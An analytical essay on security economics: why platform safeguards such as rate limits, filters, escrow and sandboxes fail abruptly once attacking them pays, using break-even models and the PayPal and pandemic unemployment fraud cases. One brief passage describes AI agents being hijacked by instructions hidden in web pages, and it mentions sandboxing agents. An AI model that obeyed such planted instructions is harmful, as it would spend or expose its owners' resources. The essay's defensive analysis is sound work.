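# Platform safeguards that fail abruptly when attacking them starts to pay

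## Safeguards enforced by a platform, and what it means for one to fail

Online platforms protect their users partly through platform safeguards, which are barriers built into the service. Examples include limits on how fast anyone can act, filters on what they can post, accounts that hold money until a deal is done, and closed environments for running strangers' code. These safeguards apply to everyone who acts on the platform, whatever their intentions. Many are not especially hard to get past, but they work because hardly anyone gains by trying. Once someone does gain, they can fail soon after.

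A payment company may limit the number of accounts one person can open. Few people try to evade the limit, because extra accounts are of little use to most of them. In 2021 PayPal began to pay new customers as much as $10 for signing up. Bloomberg reported that the company's risk managers then found bot farms (large sets of automated programs posing as people) behind many of the new accounts. Early the next year, PayPal (2022) told investors that it had identified 4.5 million accounts that it believed to be illegitimate. Those accounts could have collected at most $45 million, which is a small sum for PayPal but a large one for the owner of a bot farm.

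Those accounts amounted to about one percent of PayPal's 426 million, and John Rainey, then the chief financial officer, called the number immaterial to the overall base. It mattered more for the quarter, in which the company had planned on about 12.9 million net new accounts. The count covers campaigns that ran throughout 2021, so it doesn't show how suddenly the bots arrived. The bots almost certainly came for the bonus, and the practice continues. Pogorelec (2026), in *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown*, lists welcome bonuses among the reasons criminals open accounts.

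### Four safeguards and what they check

A rate limit caps how often an action, such as a sign-up, login attempt or server request, may happen in a given time. The platform can't directly tell which person is behind each action, so it has to count by something else. *Account and promotion abuse*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, recommends counting registrations per IP address (the network address of a connection), phone number or device fingerprint (the technical traits by which a site recognises a machine). The limit stops high-volume abuse. Someone who opens a second account by hand will probably get past it, but this does little harm. Someone who gets past it at scale gets thousands of bonuses, free trials or password guesses. The usual method is to use fake identities, also known as Sybils. One party runs many accounts as if they belonged to different people, and keeps each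 account under the limit.

A content filter checks messages, uploads or requests and blocks those that contain forbidden content. *Position* (2026), a paper on keeping AI systems controllable, describes filters ranging from fixed rules to classifiers that learn from examples and AI models that act as moderators. Someone who gets past a mail service's filter can send spam and scams to its users, and someone who gets past a chatbot's filter can get dangerous help. Attackers gain more when the software acts on what it reads. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools, may mistake instructions hidden in a web page for instructions from its owner. A filter that used to keep junk out of an inbox then has to keep strangers from using any of the agent's abilities, which may include spending money.

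With escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's payment until an agreed condition is met, such as a courier confirming delivery or the buyer approving the work. This keeps a seller from taking the money and vanishing, and a buyer from keeping the goods and refusing to pay. Escrow relies on evidence that the seller delivered what was agreed, so a cheat has to produce that evidence without delivering, for example by forging a delivery record or sending an approval from a hijacked account. The attacker gains the sum in escrow and can learn that amount from the deal beforehand, which is seldom possible with a filter.

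A sandbox is a closed environment for running code, or an AI agent, that the operator has no reason to trust. The code can run freely inside, but the sandbox checks each attempt to reach outside, such as opening a file, using a password or contacting another machine. For network traffic, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends refusing all outgoing connections by default, allowing only vetted destinations and logging everything. Depending on what surrounds the sandbox, an attacker who gets out may gain other customers' data, the operator's credentials or just a machine from which to launch the next attack.

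The other way to protect a platform is to work on the participants, by appealing to people's honesty, training staff, or training an AI model to refuse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with traffic safety, where driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras change the road. Escrow would count as what the paper calls a commitment device, which enforces agreements between agents from outside. The same division exists within an AI agent, where the model only proposes an action and the software around it determines whether the command executes (*When Agents Act Unwatched*, 2026).

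A barrier works even on people the platform doesn't know or who lie to it. *SoK* describes controls in the environment as limiting what an agent can reach "regardless of its internal logic", and the same applies to people. But a barrier doesn't remove the wish to cheat, so expense or difficulty is all that holds back those who have it. Chan and colleagues regard barriers and changes to the agent itself as often complementary. That seems right, since training a model well is little protection if the software around it makes passwords too easy to get.

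### Cost, payoff and the point where an attack pays

Cryptographers have long rated a cipher by what it would cost to crack. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed rating whole systems the same way, by their cost to break, defined as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a weakness. The cost to break is therefore the most efficient attacker's cost. For a platform safeguard, it is what that attacker must spend to get past the safeguard once, counting labour, tools and computing.

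For account limits, much of that figure is the market price of accounts and tools, so an attacker who can buy them needs money more than skill. Okta, a company that sells login systems, found dozens of websites with the same design that sold account-related products and other aids to fraud. These included phone farms for managing large numbers of accounts, residential proxies (which route traffic through household connections) and browsers that disguise the machine. One group, Storm-1152, created and sold 750 million fraudulent Outlook and Hotmail accounts, and Microsoft took legal action against it in December 2023.

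The payoff is what an attacker expects to gain from getting past the safeguard, after allowing for the chance of failure and of punishment. It is usually much smaller than the sum at risk. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that a criminal must average the gain over all attempts, including failures, and then turn access into money, which is often the hard part. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a go-between, often unwitting, to send the money on by an irreversible route. Each go-between can be used only once or twice.

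Weak protection can last a long time under these conditions. Dinei Florêncio and Herley give the example of pets' names in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

The break-even point is the payoff at which an attack stops losing money. Suppose a fake account costs $3 to set up and the sign-up bonus is $2. Each fake account loses a dollar, so a sensible attacker stays away. If the bonus rises to $4, or stays at $2 while the cost falls to $1, each account earns a dollar. The difference between these changes doesn't matter to the attacker, but it matters to the platform's staff because they choose the bonus and know the day it starts, while the cost can fall in a market they never look at.

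Schechter notes in a footnote, however, that a system that costs $1,000 to break ought to protect $100 from a thief only if the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Often the thief can. A reusable break is a way past a safeguard that works many times or against many targets, and each further use lowers the cost per theft. Online scammers save money in much the same way. Pogorelec describes how they reuse phishing kits, hosting arrangements and payment systems, so that a replacement site can go up within hours of a takedown.

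AI companies have recently become more profitable to attack. A free trial of ordinary software costs the seller almost nothing and gives a thief little to resell, but a trial of an AI service includes tokens, units of computing that have resale value. Roberts (2026) reports in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft* that Collison, Stripe's chief executive, put token thieves at one in six new sign-ups. Collison's colleague Emily Sands told Roberts that abuse of free trials had more than doubled in six months.

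Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, report a steeper increase, also using Stripe's data, with 6.2 times as many abusive trials from November 2025 to February 2026. The two figures cover different months and may not count the same thing. Abuse does seem to have grown fast, but the multiple is less certain because an improving detector also finds more abuse, and Stripe sells the detector. Lin and Wang also estimate that blocking about 550,000 suspect trials at four AI companies prevented $4.4 million in losses. That is about $8 a trial, close to PayPal's bonus, although a company's loss is not quite the same as a thief's gain.

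Falling cost is harder to document. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda describes a case in which an AI model made 1,000 attempts, at about $20 of computing each, and found a software flaw that human reviewers and automated testing had missed for twenty-seven years. One case can't show how costs have changed over time. But sandboxes are also software and could be searched for flaws in the same way, and many people who could never have hired a team of specialists could afford $20,000.

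Crossing the break-even point does not always cause a surge in attacks. Suppose again that the bonus doubles from $2 to $4. If fake sign-ups rise from fifty a week to a hundred, the safeguard has weakened in proportion to the payoff. A rise from fifty to fifty thousand would be an abrupt failure, meaning that successful attacks increase far out of proportion to the rise in payoff that caused them. A fall in attackers' costs can have the same effect. Whether a safeguard weakens proportionately or fails abruptly depends on how much costs differ between attackers and on what else slows them down, such as a shortage of go-betweens.

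A safeguard can fail in this way without malfunctioning. The rate limiter may still count addresses and phone numbers correctly while a bot farm supplies as many of both as it needs. A single successful cheat is not a failure in this sense, since any large platform has some.

### Security economics

Researchers began analyzing security in terms of incentives around 2000. In May of that year, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, asked the economist Hal Varian why American banks spent less on security than British banks, although the American banks bore more of the liability for card fraud. Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that Varian called it a classic case of moral hazard, in which people grow careless because somebody else pays for the damage.

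Many people credit Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* with starting the economics of information security, which had its first workshop in June 2002. The paper opens with the example of the banks. If an American customer disputed a cash-machine transaction, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there neglected their systems until they suffered epidemics of fraud. Anderson makes the general point in the *Economics* chapter of his textbook that many security failures come less from technical error than from wrong incentives, and that trouble is likely where the people who guard a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails.

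That mainly concerns defenders. The break-even point applies the same economics to attackers. Both applied at PayPal, where a sales campaign created the payoff for attackers and the risk managers had to deal with the attacks it attracted.

It is less clear whether attackers respond as sharply as the arithmetic implies. The history of hacked computers gives some support. The idea that such machines could earn money was already old by 2003, when the Sobig family of viruses brought virus-writing and spam together, yet few defenders noticed the change until too late (CircleID, 2021). But Anderson's textbook describes the patterns of cybercrime as remarkably stable through the 2010s, even as phones replaced laptops and servers moved to the cloud. Costs and payoffs must have shifted a good deal in those years, so if every shift past break-even set off a rush of attacks, those patterns should have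 changed more than they did.

Abrupt failures may be common but local, so they don't show up in the totals. Or they may be rare, and cases like PayPal's may be memorable for that reason. It is still unclear whether safeguards fail abruptly, which ones do (there is no obvious reason why a rate limit and a sandbox should behave alike), and whether an operator who had watched the right prices could have predicted the failure.

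## When an attack starts to pay: the break-even condition

Economists had a theory of offenders who respond to costs and payoffs long before online platforms existed. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. The essay uses this account instead of explanations based on skull types, inheritance or disenchantment with society.

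Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the chance of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the offender's utility, meaning how much a given sum is worth to that person. For someone who cares only about the average result in money, this shrinks to Y − pf. Suppose that a day of opening fake accounts brings in $300 and carries a 5 percent chance of a $2,000 penalty. The day is worth $200 on average, so it should attract people who can't earn $200 a day in some other way.

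That alternative income varies a great deal between countries. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses it to check a model of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the model, a gang of ten makes 200 attacks a year, of which 6.4 percent succeed and bring in $165,000 each on average. That comes to $210,000 per member, or perhaps $150,000 after costs, which is five times the $30,000 a year that the paper assumes for a cybersecurity professional in Russia but unexceptional for one in Western Europe or the United States. Although these incomes are modelled rather than observed, they show how the same attack can pay in one country and not in another.

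### A flaw that works more than once

Becker's offender weighs one offence at a time, but a thief who has found a flaw in widely used software has already done most of the work for the next theft. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), Schechter and Smith built on Becker's model to work out what such a flaw is worth. They model the simplest form of reusable break, in which a thief robs one organisation after another through the same unreported flaw until somebody notices how the thief gets in and the manufacturer repairs the flaw.

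Each attempt brings in the loot if it succeeds and costs a fine if it leads to a conviction. Call the average profit from one attempt A, the chance that an attempt exposes the flaw x, and the value of the whole series V. After the first attempt the thief still has a working flaw with probability 1 − x, and is then in exactly the same position as at the start. So V = A + (1 − x)V, which gives V = A ÷ x. Written out in full:

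value of the flaw = (chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × fine) ÷ chance that a theft exposes the flaw

A thief who succeeds in half of all attempts, steals $2,000 each time, and faces an expected fine of $100 per attempt makes an average profit of $900 per attempt. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of exposing the flaw, the flaw is worth $90,000 to the thief. Finding it costs $100,000, so nobody looks for it, and the organisations that use the software see no thefts.

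If the loot rises by 12 percent, to $2,240, the average profit becomes $1,020 and the flaw is worth $102,000, which is $2,000 more than it costs to find. A thief who knows this will search for the flaw and then use it about 100 times before someone exposes it, succeeding about 50 times. The safety margin, the cost to break divided by the payoff, falls only from 1.11 to 0.98. But attacking is profitable when the margin is below one, and a single decision to search leads to about 100 attempts.

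Defenders can reduce the flaw's value to a thief, though some ways work much better than others. Starting from $102,000, doubling the chance of exposure halves the value to $51,000. Halving the success rate lowers it slightly more, to $46,000, because the thief still risks the same fine. Doubling the expected fine lowers it only to $92,000. Any of these would make the attack unprofitable here, but the flaw was barely worth finding to begin with. Schechter and Smith warn that a thief can also buy detection tools sold as standard products and practise against them. They expect custom tools to work best, and those cost the most.

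Before the search, the loot has to exceed $2,200 for the attack to pay. After the search, the $100,000 is spent, so each further theft pays if the loot exceeds its expected fine of $200. An operator who notices the attack and cuts the loot to $2,000 will therefore not stop it, even though the same limit would have prevented the attack if set before the search. When Schechter and Smith allow victims to differ, the thief continues as long as the next victim's expected loot exceeds the expected fine, and so also robs small organisations that would not have justified the search on their own.

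### Attacking everyone at once

A thief may prefer to automate the attack and hit many targets before anyone can write and install a repair. Exposure then comes too late to protect those targets, so Schechter and Smith leave it out of this case. The thief is still held back because each extra target slightly raises the risk of losing everything, for instance if investigators trace the attack and recover the loot. The thief should keep adding targets until the gain from one more no longer makes up for the added risk to the loot from all the others.

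Suppose that each target holds $500 and adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that the thief loses everything. The best number of targets is then about 500. The thief has a 50% chance of getting away, so the attack is worth 0.5 × 500 × $500, or $125,000. If only 100 organisations use the product, the thief attacks all of them and has a 90% chance of getting away, but the attack is worth just $45,000. With a search cost of $100,000, growth in the number of customers is enough to make the product worth attacking once it has about 277 of them.

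Wide use may raise the cost to break somewhat, since the maker of a popular product can afford more testing. But there is no reason to expect that cost to rise in proportion to the number of customers, whereas the payoff very nearly does at first. Schechter and Smith conclude that an organisation's safety depends on what a thief could take from everyone who uses the same system. This applies to a small shop that buys its login checks from a large supplier, and the shop may not know what the supplier's other customers are protecting.

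Automation has drawbacks for the thief. A program has to recognise what is worth stealing without human help, it relies on the same assumptions about every victim, and a large number of break-ins is hard to hide. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much, and argues that most types of attack aren't scalable. An attack that needs even a little work for each victim, such as learning their pets' names, isn't scalable.

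A defender can sometimes add that work deliberately. Herley's examples are a small charge for each email and address space layout randomisation, which places the parts of a program at unpredictable locations in memory, so a break that worked on one machine needs fresh effort on the next. Schechter and Smith recommend variety for a similar reason. If organisations all use the same defence, a thief who has beaten it once runs hardly any extra risk by beating it elsewhere. These measures reduce the number of times a break can pay, even if the first break is no harder.

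### How much a barrier has to block

For a single attempt the break-even condition is simpler, and it shows how quickly a growing prize can outrun a good filter. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, derive it from an attacker who pays a fixed cost per attempt and wins the prize only if the defence fails. Attacking a defended target stops paying when

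block rate > 1 − cost ÷ prize

If the prize is 10 times the cost of an attempt, the defence has to block more than 90 percent of attempts. At 100 times the cost it has to block more than 99 percent, and at 1,000 times more than 99.9 percent. Each tenfold increase in the prize requires a tenfold cut in the share of attempts that get through, even though the rise in the percentage blocked looks small. If each attempt costs a dollar, a filter that blocks 99 percent of them makes attacking unprofitable when the prize is $95 but profitable when it is $105.

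When attempts get cheaper, a safeguard must also block a larger share of them to keep attacks unprofitable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that attacks with low success rates can still pay as AI models become cheaper to run.

Attackers don't have to stop after one attempt, of course. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, let the attacker choose how many times to try, in a model that they adapted from a Cold War study of weapons deployment. Each try costs c and succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and the attacker wins the prize G once if at least one try succeeds. They find that the best number of tries is zero whenever

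s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G)

For a prize of 100 times the cost, the break-even threshold is just under 1 percent, which corresponds to a block rate of about 99 percent. A defender can therefore reduce a rational attacker's effort to zero without a perfect barrier.

The attacker's effort climbs fast just past the threshold. Suppose a barrier lets through 1 percent of tries. When the prize is 99 times the cost of a try, the attacker's best choice is to stay away. At 125 times the cost, the best plan is about 23 tries, which gives a 20 percent chance of getting in. At 200 times, it is about 70 tries and a 50 percent chance. A moderate rise in the prize can therefore turn a barrier that nobody tested into one that fails half the time, even without the jump at the threshold that occurred with the thief who had to buy a flaw first.

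Attackers' effort can rise when a defence improves. In Ebel and Mitra's main illustration, the prize is 10 times the cost of a try. If the barrier is very weak and each try has a 75 percent chance of success, the attacker needs only about two tries. At 24 percent, the attacker does best with an average of 3.7. Effort then declines as the chance falls further, reaching zero at about 9.5 percent. The overall chance of a breach falls throughout, as *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, makes explicit. An operator who has just strengthened a poor barrier may therefore see more attempts and wrongly conclude that the money was wasted.

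Ebel and Mitra call the spending that brings attacks to zero the price of deterrence. In the same illustration, a breach would cost the defender 10 units, and deterrence costs 6.9. Stopping at 2.15 units, where attack effort peaks, leaves a total expected cost of about 8.5, and spending nothing leaves 9.3, so full deterrence is the least costly of the three. In other cases the defender does best to spend a moderate amount and accept some attacks, or to spend nothing. A slight difference in how weak the system was at the start can change which option is best.

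All this assumes that a defence keeps working once it is in place. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, an attacker's spending on AI both strengthens attacks and wears down existing defences, so a larger defence gives the attacker more to wear down. If defences wear down slowly, the attacker stops spending on AI once the defence reaches a moderate level, but if they wear down fast, both sides keep spending heavily. An attacker who stops spending on AI still attacks by conventional means, so the model has no equivalent of Ebel and Mitra's complete withdrawal. Their threshold is probably best read as a level that the defender has to keep spending to maintain, and the cost may rise.

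### Many attackers with different costs

A platform faces many possible attackers, each with a different break-even point. Becker knew that offenders differ in education, wealth, upbringing and much else, but used averages "for simplicity". Averaging does little harm in deciding how many police to hire, but it matters much more in predicting whether a barrier will fail suddenly, because an average hides how many possible attackers are just short of breaking even.

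Suppose that attackers' costs follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the costs form a bell curve. Half the median cost is then as far from the middle as twice the median. An attacker joins in when the payoff exceeds his or her own cost, so the share attacking is

Φ(ln(payoff ÷ median cost) ÷ σ)

where Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability and σ (sigma) measures how widely the costs spread. Let the payoff rise by 56 percent, from 0.8 to 1.25 times the median cost:

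| Spread (σ) | Costs of the middle two-thirds, as multiples of the median | Share attacking before | Share attacking after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.65 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.37 to 2.72 | 41% | 59% |

The number attacking grows about 77-fold when attackers are nearly identical, but by 43 percent when they are very different, which is less than the payoff grew. The barrier, the median cost and the change in payoff are the same in every row, so the failure is abrupt because the attackers are similar.

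If the payoff starts far below the median cost, the share of people attacking can rise by a large proportion even when their costs vary widely. With σ at 1, raising the payoff from 5 percent to about 8 percent of the median cost increases that share from roughly 0.14 to 0.54 percent, almost fourfold. On a platform with few attacks to begin with, this could look like the start of a collapse. But each further rise in payoff by the same proportion would produce a smaller proportional increase in attackers, whereas attackers with similar costs would nearly all start at about the same payoff.

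How similar real attackers are probably depends on what they need for the attack. If getting past a safeguard takes skill, costs should vary widely because attackers' skill does. Once someone sells a reusable way past it at a fixed price, most buyers face nearly the same cost. The websites that Okta found selling accounts and phone farms may have evened out the cost of getting around account limits in this way. Differences in legal income make attackers less alike. The Russian and the American in the ransomware example could buy the same tools and still differ on whether an attack is worth their time.

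Varshney and Wu (2026), in *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture*, model attacks on future mobile networks by both existing attackers and newcomers. Existing attackers increase their effort smoothly as the reward rises. In the main example, doubling the return on each unit of effort doubles the effort and so quadruples the defender's loss. Newcomers have different starting costs, and better defence reduces the number who would profit from starting. In such a model, a sudden surge can come only from newcomers, and only if many of them have similar starting costs. Varshney and Wu also find that once the ordinary routes are well protected, the remaining threat comes increasingly from people able to invent new ones. These people are likely to be few and unlike each other, though that could change if one of them sells the invention.

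How abruptly attacking starts or stops may also depend on who learns from whom. Bashir and colleagues simulated agents that tended to copy more successful ones. When every agent could copy any other, attacking faded gradually as it became more expensive or the defence improved. On a grid where each agent dealt only with its four neighbours, the population switched sharply between attacking and defending. The break-even condition was the same in both cases. The result is a reason to doubt that costs alone determine how sharp the change is. But it is weak evidence of how sharp the change would be on a platform, because every simulated agent can both attack and defend, which fits national cyber agencies better than bot farms and payment companies.

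### Where the assumptions are weakest

Few attackers work through a formula before they start, and Becker's theory doesn't require them to. He explicitly says he does not assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". The theory requires only that people tend to do more of what pays. Attackers who misjudge their chances may well keep going for a while, but someone who loses money on every fake account has to stop eventually. Assuming rationality is therefore safer for attacks that go on for months than for one person's behaviour on one day.

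Attitudes to risk are more of a problem. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in which a higher chance of conviction usually deterred offenders more than a harsher punishment did. In his model, this means that offenders like risk and will accept a lower average income from crime than they could earn in safer, legal work. If online attackers are similar, some will attack before the average profit turns positive, and a safety margin slightly above one won't stop them. The studies concern offences such as burglary and car theft in the 1960s, so they are limited evidence about online attacks. Even so, a calculated loss of two cents on the dollar gives an operator little assurance that nobody will attack.

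Attackers also have to know the payoff, but often they can't. Herley points out that profitable victims look like everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker needs one attempt in twenty to succeed, they have to find a visible trait 500 times as common among the good targets. Herley thinks few attackers can, and that most good targets escape as a result. The uneven distribution of wealth makes good targets even harder to find. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper of his, fewer than 2 percent of people in the United States have above-average wealth, so an attacker who spends effort on each victim has to ignore almost everyone.

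Mistaken estimates spread out the failure much as differences in cost do, because some attackers arrive too early and others too late. Defenders can make estimates less reliable. Herley suggests creating phantom bank accounts that exist only to waste attackers' effort. If half the accounts that look worth robbing are phantoms, the average payoff per attempt is cut in half. Attackers have much less to misjudge when the platform itself announces the prize. Everyone who saw PayPal's offer knew what a new account could earn, and an attacker only needed to check the price of making one. The simple arithmetic should therefore work best for sign-up bonuses and published rewards.

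The break-even condition works worst for attackers who don't want money. Becker counts income as "monetary plus psychic", so his theory can accommodate an attacker who enjoys the damage, but the psychic part has no market price. Schechter and Smith name terrorists, who gain from destruction whether or not they take anything, and competitors, who gain from the victim's losses and may care about only one target. Such attackers can also skip turning access into cash, which is difficult. A cost to break that is ten times what a thief could steal may not deter a rival company, and the operator would have to estimate the rival's gain from the harm it could do.

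## What makes the failure sudden or slow

The chance of punishment often depends on how many other people are cheating, although the break-even condition treats it as fixed. A platform's staff can review only so many suspicious accounts in a week, so as cheating spreads, each cheater runs less risk and more people have reason to join in. Mark Kleiman, a crime-policy researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, called this enforcement swamping. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) compares offenders to prey animals, which are safer in a herd.

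### Enforcement swamping

Suppose that 1,000 people could cheat on a platform, and that its staff can catch and punish 100 of them a week. That is the platform's enforcement capacity. The penalty is $1,000. As long as no more than 100 people cheat, the staff catch them all. Beyond that, the average penalty per cheat is

$1,000 × 100 ÷ number of cheats

With 200 cheats this comes to $500, and with 1,000 it comes to $100.

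For any gain between $100 and $1,000, it is stable for nobody to cheat and also for everybody to cheat. If nobody cheats, the first person to try will certainly lose $1,000, which is more than they would gain, so nobody starts. Once everybody is cheating, the average loss is only $100, less than the gain, so nobody stops. In Kleiman's own example, 1,000 commuters can either pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 fine from a ticket-writer who can write 100 tickets a day. They may all park legally or all park illegally, depending on how they began.

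Between these two situations there is a tipping point. At a gain of $500 it is 200 cheats. A smaller burst dies out, because the average penalty is still above $500, but a larger one grows until everyone has joined. The higher the gain, the smaller the burst that is needed:

| Gain from cheating | Number of cheats at the tipping point |
|---|---|
| $200 | 500 |
| $400 | 250 |
| $500 | 200 |
| $800 | 125 |
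| $950 | about 105 |

An operator whose platform has no cheats would see no difference between the first row and the last. The gain from cheating could rise almost fivefold without any extra violations, and then a burst of cheating that the platform would once have recovered from sets off a collapse.

After the collapse, lowering the gain restores order only if it falls below $100, because the average penalty stays at $100 while everyone is cheating. Otherwise, the platform needs more staff. At a gain of $500, it would have to punish more than 500 people a week to make cheating unprofitable, although a capacity of 100 a week had been enough to prevent it. The extra staff can leave once fewer than 200 people are still cheating. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) conclude in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* that when the rewards of an illicit trade rise, enforcement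 does more good before the trade has grown than afterwards.

A temporary shock can therefore do lasting damage. Suppose illness halves the staff's capacity to 50 for a few weeks. At a gain of $500, the tipping point drops from 200 cheats to 100. If 250 people are cheating by the time the staff are back at full capacity, cheating keeps growing because it is already past the normal tipping point.

The same feedback can help the enforcer. *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), by Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, uses game theory and simulations to show that concentrating punishment on some offenders can restore order with less punishment overall, especially after a warning. Kleiman gives a two-person example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), published on The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob can each obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, but the enforcer can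 punish only one of them per round. If both break the rule, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the $10 cost of obeying, so both break it. If the enforcer announces that it will always punish Al first when he breaks the rule, Al obeys. Bob would then be the only offender and certain to be punished, so he obeys too. The enforcer ends up punishing nobody, with the same capacity as before.

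This probably wouldn't work against a bot farm. Kleiman admits that his commuters could swamp the ticket-writer again if they all agreed to park illegally on the same day, but he thinks they are unlikely to. A bot farm's owner controls all the accounts and doesn't need an agreement. In the first example, the staff can impose at most $100,000 in penalties a week, however many accounts cheat. At a gain of $500 per account, a bot farm with 150 accounts would make $75,000 and lose $100,000. With 1,000 accounts, it would make $500,000 and still lose only $100,000. Announcing which accounts the staff will check first doesn't change this, because the owner cares only about the total.

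The example also works only if the penalty is larger than the gain. Platforms can rarely fine anyone, and losing a throwaway account that cost $3 is little deterrent. Swamping matters more where a cheat has something substantial to lose, such as an established shop or a deposit. It also matters mainly where people do the checking, since a program that checks every sign-up can usually handle a few thousand more.

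Real cheats differ in what they stand to gain, which would make the change more gradual if the chance of detection were fixed, but swamping can make it sudden again. If the gains of the 1,000 people are spread evenly from zero to $1,000, the number of cheats is still stable at two levels, zero and about 887. The tipping point is about 113 cheats, lower than the 200 when everyone gains $500, because those with the most to gain join early. Recovery is also easier, since a capacity of just over 250 is enough to end mass cheating, compared with just over 500 when everyone gains the same.

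How long a collapse takes depends on how fast people notice that the risk has changed. Kleiman thinks quadrupling the number of ticket-writers might take weeks or months to change parking habits, because a driver who gets a ticket now and then can't easily tell a 10 percent risk from a 40 percent one. The operator of a bot farm that tries hundreds of accounts a day could notice a change like that within hours.

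The argument has decent theoretical support. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, also find that more than one stable outcome arises naturally when enforcers must fix their resources in advance. Field evidence is thinner. Kleiman cites a probation programme and a local crackdown on drug dealing as signs that concentrated enforcement is feasible, but neither shows that a platform would tip at a calculable number of cheats.

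### Defenders who depend on one another

Defenders can tip as well. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) study cases in which one party's security depends on what others do. Their main example is an airline that screens its own passengers' luggage but also takes bags from other airlines. If those airlines don't screen, a bomb may destroy the plane anyway, so the airline gets less for what it spends on screening.

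Heal and Kunreuther's 2002 version has three airlines. Screening costs each of the two lower-risk airlines $85 a trip, and an explosion would cost $1,000. When nobody screens, screening is worth only $71.25 to either of them, mainly because the third airline is very likely to pass them a bomb. Once the third airline screens, screening is worth at least $90 to each of the other two, so both adopt it. If all three screen and the third stops, screening is worth at most $75 to each of the other two, so they stop as well, even though their costs and the bombers' skill haven't changed.

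The figures are deliberately extreme, since no airline faces a 10 percent chance of a bomb on every trip. But online services depend on one another in much the same way. A shop gains less from guarding its customers' passwords if another site leaks the same passwords. Heal and Kunreuther report that in a large network of unprotected computers, any one owner's incentive to pay for protection approaches zero. They recommend persuading the parties that put others at most risk to invest in protection, which may lead the rest to do the same.

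Mutual dependence can slow a collapse rather than make it more likely. For example, each person who gets vaccinated makes vaccination less valuable to everyone else, so if some people stop getting vaccinated, others have more reason to start.

### Attack tools for sale

A market in attack tools can let many people use an attack that one person discovered. Suppose that a way past a safeguard costs $100,000 to develop and earns each user $2,000. Nobody would develop it for personal use. But a developer who can sell it for $500 recovers the cost with the 200th sale, and each buyer keeps $1,500. The number of attackers then goes from zero to at least 200 without any change in what the safeguard protects. In 2014 Herley suspected that suppliers of this kind took much of the money in online crime. He cited a market that sold access to hacked machines for $100 to $180 per thousand.

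Selling an attack tool can also shorten the attack's life. A widespread attack soon alerts defenders and, as Herley points out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, attracts rival criminals. A tool with 200 buyers is likely to become known sooner than one a single thief keeps secret. The failure is then sudden but may be short if the defender can repair the weakness quickly.

### Pandemic unemployment benefits

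American unemployment insurance in 2020 is probably the largest well-documented case of a safeguard failing this fast. It isn't an online platform in the usual sense, but most people applied through state websites, and its safeguards were the familiar identity checks, eligibility rules and waiting period.

Unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to 14.7 percent in April. *Why Unemployment Insurance Fraud Surged During the Pandemic*, a 2024 report by the federal Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, describes how states' fraud checks weakened. States handled 15 times as many claims in the first three months of the pandemic as in the same months of 2019. They had based their staffing on earlier claim numbers, which were the lowest since the 1970s, and many moved fraud investigators to processing claims. Congress paid states to drop the usual waiting week, which had given them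 time to look for fraud. It also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed and gig workers, who for the first nine months could self-certify that the pandemic had put them out of work.

The payoff rose at the same time. AEI's *New Scorecard Report Promotes Better Use of Data to Prevent Unemployment Fraud* says a supplement of $600 a week, initially added to every unemployment payment, made the system a far richer target. Criminals could also use a stolen identity more than once. In 11 of the 45 prosecutions the Accountability Committee reviewed, they had used the same information to claim in several states, and in one case they had claimed in nine.

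In *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated the fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid. GAO reviewed a sample of payments, compared them with other federal records and extrapolated the result to all payments. According to The Washington Times (2023), it flagged payments to people listed as dead and payments with several indications of fraud. The Department of Labor objected that the method probably overstated the total, and GAO disagreed.

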